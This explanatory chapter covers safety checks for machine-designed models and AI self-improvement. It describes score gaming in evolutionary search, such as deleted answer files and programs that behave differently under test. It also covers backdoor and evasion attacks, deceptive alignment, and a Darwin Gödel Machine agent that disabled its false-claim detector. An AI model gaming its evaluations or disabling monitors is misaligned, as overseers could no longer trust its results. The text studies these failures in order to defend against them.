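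The textbook's judgement therefore still holds for these results. But a part becomes fundamental only after other people have used it widely, and CFDN is too new for that to have happened.

### A test sequence

An architecture that wins a search should go through four tests before anyone adopts it for large models:

1. Retrain the winner and a tuned baseline at the search size with at least three new seeds each. With three runs each and the variation in Zhao and colleagues' baseline, a gain of 0.5 points would probably be real, but a gain of 0.2 could easily be luck.

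2. Test both designs on data and kinds of task that played no part in the search. The models should work as users will use them, for example by writing whole answers, and the report should give every test separately as well as the average.

3. Train both at two or more larger sizes, tuning the learning rate for each. With the search size, this gives at least three points from which to judge whether the gain is shrinking. The runs need to be complete. At 3 billion weights, HybridNorm diverged within the first 8% of training, but another design, HyperConnections, lasted until 42%.

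4. Measure training time, memory use and the speed of the finished model on the hardware that will run it. In Narang and colleagues' tests, one change to the output layer improved quality but made the model almost 40% slower. The baseline should train for as long as the new design, even if it completes more steps in that time.

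## Checking a machine-designed model for safety

An architecture can perform well on new data, at larger sizes and on real hardware and still be unsafe. Its score may come from a flaw in the test, or it may be easy to attack. A trained agent may pursue the wrong goal in a new situation, and a system that learns from live users may become more accurate by changing those users. Human-designed models can have these problems too, but automated design adds to the risk because a search compares thousands of candidates by one score and nobody examines most of them.

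The evidence for the four concerns differs in kind:

| Concern | What experiments have shown | What is still argument or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The search satisfies the score but not the intention | Many documented cases, in several kinds of evolutionary search | How often it happens in architecture search |
| Searched architectures are easier to attack | Ten searched networks tended to do worse than seven hand-designed ones under five kinds of attack | Whether a preference for fast learners is the main cause |
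| A trained learner pursues another objective | Some agents keep their skills in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal | Whether models will develop an internal search with its own objective, or hide that objective |
| The outer loop rewards influence over the data | It happens in two very simple tests and a simulated news service | Whether it happens in real products |

### When the score and the intention differ

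A fitness score is a proxy for what the researchers want. Evolution selects candidates only by their score, and exploiting a flaw in the measurement often takes fewer changes than solving the task. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of surprising results, chosen from 90 that researchers submitted about their own experiments. Many of the accounts involve flawed scores.

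Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The answers changed every generation, so the networks could not inherit them. The best networks nevertheless had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by reversing its last choice without looking at the object. The researchers solved the problem by randomising the order.

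Another case involved GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. In one experiment, the fitness score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. Many programs got perfect scores although they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the text files, and the test gave every program a perfect score when they were missing. This kind of failure can also happen when a language model writes candidate architectures as code, unless the search prevents candidates from changing any files but their own.

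In the third case, a safety test failed. Charles Ofria studied small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to block mutations that made them copy faster. He put each mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then made the test inputs random, like those in the normal environment. The programs evolved to copy faster only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, after which it could copy faster in the normal environment. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment.

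These accounts show that score exploitation happens, but not how often, because Lehman and colleagues selected them for being surprising. In each case, strange results alerted the researchers to a mistake that they could then correct. An exploit that adds only half a point of accuracy would give researchers no reason to look for a mistake.

The recent automated search for Context-First DeltaNet scored models on an easier skill than writing whole answers. Most of the large gain in retrieval disappeared when the models had to write whole answers themselves. No agent tampered with the test in this search, but the Darwin Gödel Machine has gamed its score more directly.

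Xu and colleagues designed ASI-ARCH to discard any architecture whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because a loss that low probably means information has leaked. A language model learns to predict the next token, so a layer that accidentally gives it access to later tokens makes the task trivial. If DeltaNet's loss is 3.0, the search would discard any candidate with a loss of 2.6, even a real breakthrough, but keep one whose smaller leak lowers its loss to 2.8. A more direct test is to change the end of a text and confirm that the model's predictions for the beginning stay the same.

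These cases suggest several checks. The scoring code and correct answers should be kept where candidates cannot change them. The finalists need a second test, not used in the search, that measures the same ability in a different way. Someone should read the winner's code, especially after a sudden jump in scores. Another check is to remove information the model should need and see whether its score drops. In the food experiment, hiding the objects would have exposed the trick, because the networks would have kept their high scores. Ofria's experience suggests also measuring behaviour in normal use, because a candidate can pass a separate test by behaving differently during it.

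### Are searched architectures easier to attack?

Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, compared ten networks found by automated search with seven designed by humans, including ResNet and DenseNet. Of the ten, only AmoebaNet was evolved. Most of the others came from DARTS and related methods, and one was picked at random from the search space. They trained all 17 networks for 600 epochs with the same settings on three sets of small images. The searched networks were at least as accurate as most of the human designs, scoring 96.7% to 97.2% on CIFAR-10 compared with 95.1% to 96.8%.

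The researchers then tried five kinds of attack:

- **Evasion** changes an image too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network assigns it to a class the attacker has chosen. On CIFAR-10, this worked against the searched networks more than 90% of the time when the target was the second most likely class, and more than 75% of the time when it was the least likely.
- **Poisoning** corrupts the training data. With 20% of the CIFAR-100 labels changed at random, the searched networks lost about four points more accuracy than the human-designed ones.
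- **A backdoor** makes a network give the attacker's answer whenever an image contains a particular pattern. This worked almost every time against most of the searched networks on CIFAR-10 and lowered their normal accuracy by less than three points.
- **Functionality stealing** trains a copy from a network's answers to many queries. Copies of searched networks generally matched the originals more closely.
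- **Membership inference** tries to determine whether a particular image was in the training data. On CIFAR-100, the attack was close to guessing for the human designs, at about 0.5 on its scale, and more than 0.05 higher on average for the searched ones.

The searched networks also tended to fail on the same images. In one test, more than 300 of 1,000 attacked images fooled seven of the ten searched networks, while fewer than 10 fooled all seven human designs. Part of this difference comes from the group sizes, because it is easier to fool seven networks out of ten than seven out of seven.

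Pang and colleagues trace the problem to scoring candidates long before their training is complete, as most searches do. This favours networks that learn fast at the start. Such networks have gradients that vary little from one image to the next and still point in a useful direction after a training step. Before training, the variation was more than 100 times smaller in the searched networks than in the human-designed ones. An attacker also follows a gradient when altering an image, so the properties that make a network easy to train can also leave it open to attack. Networks that learn fast also tend to have wide, shallow cells with several skip connections.

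To test this explanation, the researchers changed the DARTS design in two ways, making the cell deeper and replacing its skip connections with convolutions:

| Version of DARTS | Evasion, second most likely class | Evasion, least likely class | Backdoor success | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0% | 86.7% | 99.9% | 0.562 |
| Deeper cell | 88.3% | 72.7% | 90.4% | 0.534 |
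| No skip connections | 93.0% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 0.531 |
| Both changes | 82.0% | 65.6% | 84.2% | 0.527 |

The changes helped, which supports the explanation, but the attacks still usually worked. The changes also made the network more vulnerable to a different attack, poisoning, perhaps because a deeper cell has more trouble fitting the correct data.

The study covers small images and one style of search space. It includes only one evolved network, so it can't show whether evolution is safer or riskier than other search methods, and it predates searches in which a language model writes the code. The networks in the main comparison had no defences. After adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, DARTS was about as accurate and robust as the human designs, while another searched network, DrNAS, was less accurate and less robust.

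A search can also reward robustness directly, as several methods described in *HERCULES* (2026) do. RobNet briefly trains candidates on attacked images and measures their accuracy under attack. RACL penalises architectures whose output can change a lot after a small change in the input, and WsrNAS considers a range of attack strengths. These methods show that automated search does not have to produce vulnerable models, but it is less clear how much of their success comes from the architecture. *NERO-Net* (2026), which evolves image networks to resist attacks, points out that many earlier studies also used adversarial training, which improves robustness whatever the design.

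Evolving the loss function can make a model more robust without changing its architecture. *Effective Regularization Through Loss-Function Metalearning* (2020) tested TaylorGLO, a method that evolves the loss a network minimises in training. The evolved losses discourage overconfident outputs. Although they were selected only for accuracy, they made several architectures more robust to attack on CIFAR-10 than the standard loss did. Including attacks in the score used for selection increased robustness further. *Optimization of Neural Network Designs* reports that the related Baikal loss also makes accuracy less sensitive to random changes in a network's weights.

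TaylorGLO's robustness comes from outputs that vary smoothly, while Pang and colleagues argue that smoothness makes attacks easy. The two explanations are compatible because the first concerns how much the output changes and the second concerns how easily an attacker can follow the gradient. If an output rises by 10 for every unit of change in the input, a change of 0.1 moves it by 1. If it rises by only 1, the same change moves it by 0.1. Both functions are straight lines, so an attacker can easily find the right direction on either, but the attack does much less damage on the flatter one. A search should therefore reward outputs that change little when the input changes, and not just gradients that are easy to follow.

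The TaylorGLO tests used an attack that takes a single step along the gradient. If a network's gradients have become misleading, it can resist this attack but fail against a stronger one. Similarly, a search that scores every candidate on one fixed set of attacked images may select a network that resists only those images. *NERO-Net* argues for attacking each candidate directly.

A fair check compares how the model selected by the search and a human-designed baseline perform under attack, after both have had the same training and defences. The attacks should include one that takes many steps and one that uses only the network's outputs, with separate tests for poisoning and privacy if they matter for the product. The report should give accuracy with and without an attack. Someone could also hide tampering in the architecture itself, so retraining a design from an untrusted source doesn't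 guarantee that it is safe.

### When a trained learner has a different objective

A learned optimiser such as VeLO optimises because people built it to lower a loss they chose. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider the case where ordinary training happens to produce a model that is itself an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser. Such a model searches through possible actions or plans while it runs and selects those that score well on an objective represented inside it. For example, a network trained to play chess might learn to compare sequences of moves before choosing one.

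An agent can appear to have a goal without being a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so. An agent that has only learned to run to the right may look as if it wants to reach the end of a level. Its behaviour can't show whether it is a mesa-optimiser, because the definition concerns what happens inside the model.

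The argument for mesa-optimisers begins with varied tasks. Suppose training can put a total effort P into a model that will face N different situations, and each situation needs its own strategy. If the model makes an effort x of its own in each situation, and producing a model capable of this takes f(x) of the training effort, the effort available per situation is

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

For example, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 10x. With five situations, the total is 200 − x, which is highest when the model does no searching and training prepares every response in advance. With 100 situations, the total is 10 + 0.9x, which rises from 10 when the model does no searching to 100 when all the training effort goes into making it a good searcher. The advantage of a model that searches for itself therefore grows with the variety of tasks.

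Training selects a model for its outputs, not for its objective. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red objects would do equally well, so training won't favor either one. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent would skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

In the most serious version, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, the model behaves well during training so that its objective survives. They argue that the model must care about what happens after the next update to its weights, understand that training is selecting it, and expect the selection to end. Ordinary tests would not reveal such a model, because it would pass them deliberately. Selection alone led Ofria's copying programs to behave differently in the test, so a safety test can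 fail in a similar way even when the system being tested has no understanding or long-term objective.

The argument assumes that local methods such as gradient descent or evolution can reach a working search procedure through a series of small improvements, and that the objective inside the model will be coherent. The formula is a toy model in which situations share no useful strategy. Hubinger and colleagues ran no experiments, and in 2019 they thought that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers. They also said that the conditions for producing them were very poorly understood.

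"Risks from Learned Optimization" offers several hypotheses that bear directly on automated design. It concerns mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that run their own internal search, and it describes the closest existing research as a form of meta-learning in which a recurrent agent adapts to new tasks without changes to its weights. The paper predicts that models with more memory and capacity are more likely to become mesa-optimisers, and an architecture search could add either. Penalising slow models might make an internal search less likely, but it could also favour simple substitute goals in any mesa-optimisers that do arise. The paper also suggests that a system designing architectures for many problems might be under pressure to find one compact, general procedure.

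The evidence is stronger for the simpler claim that an agent can learn the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent trained in a game where a coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), agents did the same in mazes where the reward, a piece of cheese, had always been in the upper right corner. In another environment, agents had to use keys to open chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the numbers were reversed, the agents still collected every key, although half the keys were useless.

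A low score alone doesn't show that an agent has the wrong goal, because the agent may be unable to cope with the new environment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore also measures how well agents achieve the suspected substitute goal. In its version of the keys-and-chests experiment, an agent can reach at most three chests in the critical levels, so carrying more than three keys suggests it values keys too highly. The results suggest the agents were still capable but pursued the wrong goal.

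The remedy in the same paper focuses training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. If the coin is in an unusual place in only one of 10,000 levels, ignoring it there barely changes the average reward, so ordinary training does little to correct the habit. But the shortfall on that level is as large as it can be, so the new method would train the agent on it often. The remedy still works only if the training environment includes such a level.

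Language-model agents can also pick up useless objects. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent always succeeded when it needed a key to unlock a door. When the key did nothing, the agent still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and in a maze with two paths it took the useless key 67.3% of the time. The researchers conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games. These results are weaker than the coin result because a detour for a key doesn't mean that the agent has abandoned its task.

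*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) supports the experiments with a formal proof that training in an environment that fits more than one goal can produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. The lemma does not show that this is likely. None of this work shows that the agents contained a mesa-optimiser, and a habit of going right is enough to explain the coin result. The experiments also do not show whether machine-designed models learn wrong goals more often than other models.

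The practical check is to list the goals that fit the training data and build tests in which they lead to different actions. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simple form of this. Its agents learn to pursue an object with a certain colour and shape, and some learn to pursue a second object in a later stage of training. The test puts two objects in a new maze and counts how often the agent goes to each. For an agent trained to find a red door, a tester could offer a blue door and a red box. If the agent goes to the box, the training set needs doors of other colours. A rule such as Disco103 trains many different agents, so each new agent and environment needs its own test. This approach can't rule out deceptive alignment, because that would require reliable evidence of the model's internal objective.

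### When the outer loop rewards influence over the data

A news service can predict its readers' clicks more accurately by understanding them better, but also by changing their interests or driving away the readers who are hard to predict. If the developers only want better predictions, changing the readership is a form of cheating. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that adding an outer loop can reward this cheating even when the way predictions are scored stays the same.

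An ordinary learner may never discover how to make its future data easier to predict, because it adjusts its weights to reduce the error on the current prediction and gets no signal about the effect on later data. The experiments add population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After every T steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. A learner that has made its future data easier will score better at selection, and its copies inherit its weights.

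The first experiment is a task in which a learner predicts two random numbers, both zero on average. The best prediction for each is therefore zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. If each number has a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for one number raises its error to about 1.25 and removes the other error, so the total falls to about 1.25. A learner that considers only the current step should still predict zero.

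In the second experiment, an agent repeatedly plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. The agent is set to give future rewards no weight, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because it shows that something in the training rewards influence over the future.

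Without an outer loop, the basic learners almost never failed either test. With population-based training they often failed, especially in large populations with short intervals between selections. Krueger and colleagues then replaced population-based training with an outer loop based on reinforcement learning, and agents again cooperated if the interval was longer than one step. The problem is therefore not specific to evolution, and it can occur even without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, led to mostly cooperative behaviour in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting state. An agent that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so it tends to see cooperation followed by high rewards.

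The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner cooperates and then moves on, its replacement collects the extra reward, so selection no longer favours the learner that cooperated. In both tests, this reduced failures almost to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

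The third experiment simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article to one type of reader increased that type's interest in the topic, and readers became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training made the system more accurate and also changed the readers faster. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it changed readers more when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below, so only the stronger learners exploited their influence on readers.

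Context swapping did not work in the news simulation. The copies of the service developed different audiences, so a learner that suited one audience could be wrong for the next. Swapping didn't noticeably reduce the changes in readers when the learners used population-based training, and it hampered learning when they weren't using it.

These experiments show that adding an outer loop can change which behaviour training rewards. They don't show how large the effect would be in a real news service, because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations always change the readers. The concern applies when a candidate's outputs affect the data that will later determine its score, as with recommendations to live users. It doesn't apply to a search on a fixed dataset, such as the AmoebaNet search, where candidates could not alter the photographs in CIFAR-10. In most reinforcement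 learning, the agent is meant to influence its environment, so developers have to decide which kinds of influence they want.

Before using an outer loop on live data, developers can run the two simple tests with the method, population size and selection interval they plan to use, since a smaller population or longer interval may hide the problem. They should then compare how users change with and without the outer loop when both systems are equally accurate, because a more accurate system may change its users for other reasons. Scoring each candidate on a new random group of users would also stop it from benefiting from changes it had already caused. This might avoid the mismatch that made context swapping fail, but Krueger and colleagues did not test it.

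## When AI systems help to design their successors

The search for AmoebaNet produced a better image classifier, but that classifier played no part in later searches, so the next search would have been no better than the first. The situation changes when the product of one round helps to carry out the next. The table separates three arrangements that are easy to confuse:

| Arrangement | What improves | What carries out the next round | Example |
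|---|---|---|---|
| A search designs a separate model | The model | The same search as before | AmoebaNet, Context-First DeltaNet |
| An agent rewrites its own code | The program around a fixed language model | The rewritten agent | Darwin Gödel Machine |
| A laboratory uses its models to build the next one | The model, its training methods and the research tools | Researchers working with the newer model | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |

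The *Technical primer* (November 2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing share of research and development that companies delegate to their AI systems. "Recursive self-improvement" often means full automation, in which no human takes part.

Neither term specifies how fast progress would be. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computation stop growing. Full automation would not guarantee this, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

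### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test on coding problems.

Their system evolves coding agents. Each agent is a language model inside a program, called a scaffold, that gives the model instructions, tools and a way of working. The agents can rewrite the scaffold but not the model. One iteration has five steps:

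1. Choose a parent from the archive, which holds every working agent so far. The choice favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test results and propose one new feature.
3. Have the parent add this feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. Test the child on 10 coding tasks, then on more if it does well enough.
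5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

Over 80 iterations starting from one simple agent, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved agents could view part of a file instead of the whole file, and they made several attempts at a task and picked the best.

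The Polyglot results also show how a search inflates the winner's score. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks that the search used, a gain of 24 points, but it gained only 16.5 points on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench score may also be too high, because it comes from tasks that the search used.

The improvements carried over to another language model. The search on SWE-bench used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but when both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of tasks and the original agent solved 19.0%. The improvements transferred less evenly between benchmarks. The best agent from the SWE-bench search solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice the original agent's share, while the best agent from the Polyglot search solved only 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks.

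Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. When the original agent wrote every modification, scores rose early and then levelled off, which suggests that the rewritten agents were better at rewriting. When each new agent had to build on the latest working version instead of any agent in the archive, one bad change made later progress harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

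The agents could not retrain the language model, change how the archive worked or alter the rule for choosing parents. The approach assumes that an agent that solves more coding tasks will be better at modifying itself. This is plausible because self-modification is a coding task, but the scores don't directly measure the ability to self-modify. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

In a side experiment, the researchers used the system to reduce how often agents falsely claim to have used a tool. One agent raised its score by disabling the detection of false claims instead of making fewer of them. The archive records every code change, which lets people trace such a trick afterwards but doesn't prevent it.

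### Successors in 2026

Later systems change the scaffold or the model's weights, the two routes that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses to organise the field. Changing the scaffold is usually faster and easier to reverse, but changing the weights can spread an improvement across many tasks.

Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of recursive self-improvement, describes two agents that took the scaffold route and left their underlying models unchanged. AIDE² ran for eight days without help and found seven improvements. ELITE raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of the benchmark, from 60.0% to 85.6%.

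The overview also reports a study of what it calls the "RSI tax", in which checking the changes accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the cost. If checking accounts for 90%, a system that proposes changes at no cost would reduce the total by only 10%. Simple baselines in the same study saved about two thirds of the tokens, so researchers should compare a complicated self-improving agent with a simple one, just as they should compare an architecture search with random search.

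A November 2026 preprint by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the model received its own weights, a programming workspace and graded answers to practice mathematics problems. It could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit, and then had to submit or withdraw the edit.

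Eight reported sessions produced three edits. The best raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, another added 4.0 points, and the third added 0.5, which was not significant. Every session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not build on each other. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. The Rio Times found no independent replication, and the preprint recommends that a person approve every self-made model. The experiment is evidence that a model can find a useful change to its own weights, but not that one change makes the next easier to find.

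### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

In AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, Gemini language models rewrite programs and automated tests score them. Some of its results speed up the training of new Gemini models, though the system doesn't rewrite itself. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A new job-scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve also recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

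A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If this shortens the whole training run by 1%, the routine must have taken up about 5% of the run. Even an infinitely fast version would therefore save only about 5%. At the scale of Google's training runs, 1% is still a lot of computation, and the saving recurs in every run that uses the routine.

Faster code is also easy to check, because a test can confirm within minutes that it gives the right output in less time. Checking a new architecture can take full training runs at several sizes. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with problems whose solutions are easy to verify, and they give architecture design as an example of a problem whose solutions are not.

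### What the laboratories report

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

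The speedup from AI depends on more than its share of the work. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also assists with the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check what it does.

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, found no sustained twofold acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the card estimated the pace to be at least 1.5 times the earlier rate.

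Six weeks later, METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, arrived at a higher figure after spending about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. On those figures, the rate without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

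The company's own card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had reported 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes unreleased models. The confidence interval easily covers both numbers, so the two estimates are consistent.

The capability index is an imperfect measure of research speed. Its tasks are easy to check, and AI may be improving unusually fast on such tasks. Growth in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Models still helped mostly as assistants to researchers, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

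Outsiders cannot check the most important step in the argument, which is attributing faster progress to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply.

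Salvaggio (2026) is more sceptical in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. He points to the redactions and to the timing, since Anthropic was about to go public at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. The company had a commercial reason to appear to be making fast progress. However, METR takes no payment for such work, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that AI companies give it free access to their models.

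### When a feedback loop sustains itself

Faster progress is not necessarily self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues follow one improvement around the loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort finds better algorithms. In simplified notation, the loop sustains an acceleration if

$$r\times u\times s>1.$$

The three factors are:

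- **r**, the return to research. If research effort rises by 1%, algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by r%. Efficiency is higher when a model needs less training computation to reach the same capability.
- **u**, the proportional increase in research effort when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
- **s**, the number of index points gained for each unit of increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency.

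Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate s at 6.5 from how scores rise with training computation, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop then sustains itself only if u is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra index point would have to add about 15% to research effort.

The available evidence suggests that u is lower. In early 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude. Models had improved by about 16 points since the benefit was close to zero, so the gain was about 9% per point. The product is therefore 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56.

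Suppose researchers find a 10% improvement in efficiency. With a product of 0.56, the more capable models would help find a further 5.5%, then 3.1%, then 1.7%. The gains shrink, and efficiency ends about 24% above its starting point. If each index point added 20% to research effort instead, the product would be about 1.2, and the initial 10% would lead to a further 12%, then 14%, and so on. In this second case, growth would slow only if one of the factors fell.

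The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on uncertain numbers. The fourfold gain is probably too high, since it comes from a survey and research involves more than the engineers' own tasks. A twofold gain would halve u. But the return to research could be higher than 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, r would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to roughly 7% per point, and the reported 9% would exceed it.

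The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the contribution per point has been rising. They published in September, before METR's assessment. METR's finding doesn't refute their conclusion, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training computation as the cause, not continued growth. The condition concerns what would happen if computation stopped growing.

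### Reasons for concern

Faster research would first reduce the time available for safety work. Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every six months and needs two months to test it, which leaves four months to fix the problems found. If it finishes a model every three months and testing still takes two, only one month is left for fixes. AISI warns that development could outpace both safeguards and the measurement of capabilities. AI could also speed up testing, but only if people can rely on the AI that does it.

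Delegation also means that people see fewer of the decisions. An AI system that writes training code, runs the experiments and summarises the results could introduce an error at any stage and leave it out of the summary. People are still involved in this work. Huxiu reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but that only 11.9% of proposed code changes involved very little human interaction.

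Errors could also pass from one generation to the next. In an ordinary architecture search, a flawed score spoils one design, but a flawed model that helps to choose its successor's training data or write its tests may pass on the flaw and make the tests less likely to catch it. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could amplify a mismatch between the benchmark and what people want, and make the agent's code harder to understand. The risk would be greater if a model had learned an objective of its own and favoured successors that shared it, but no experiment described here has shown a model doing this.

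The same process could improve safety if the score rewarded it. Self-improving agents might find better safeguards or make their own code easier to inspect. The agent that disabled its detector came from an early attempt to do this, so a safety score needs the same protection from tampering as any other score.

### What could limit the pace

Research needs experiments as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. A thousand automated researchers would achieve little more than a hundred if they all had to wait for the same chips. Attempts to estimate how far clever planning can replace experiments have been inconclusive.

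New algorithms may also need larger models to be useful. In an extreme version, capability equals training computation multiplied by the smaller of computation and algorithm quality. With computation fixed at 10, raising quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising quality further to 20 adds nothing until computation grows. Past algorithmic progress has helped large models more than small ones, though researchers may have found algorithms that favor large models simply because they were building ever larger ones.

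Progress could also come in spurts. If a training process has two parts that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one, it can at most double overall efficiency. Progress then slows until AI can improve the other part too. AI might likewise advance quickly in coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and more slowly elsewhere.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Computation, data and validation might therefore slow the loop, but they are not evidence that it has already slowed.

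### What the safety frameworks measure

Developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds at which a company promises stronger precautions. For AI research, they mainly measure how much AI speeds up progress and how much of a researcher's work it can do:

| Company | Measure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which its August 2026 risk report judged against a factor of 2 | A published risk report and a safety roadmap |
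| OpenAI, "High" (2025 framework) | As useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" (2025 framework) | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

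In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. More now depends on whether the company's risk reports are accurate.

Outside reviews of those reports have been mixed. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small survey of staff. The public version of the August report stated that AI was not yet doubling the speed of research. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded this threshold, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

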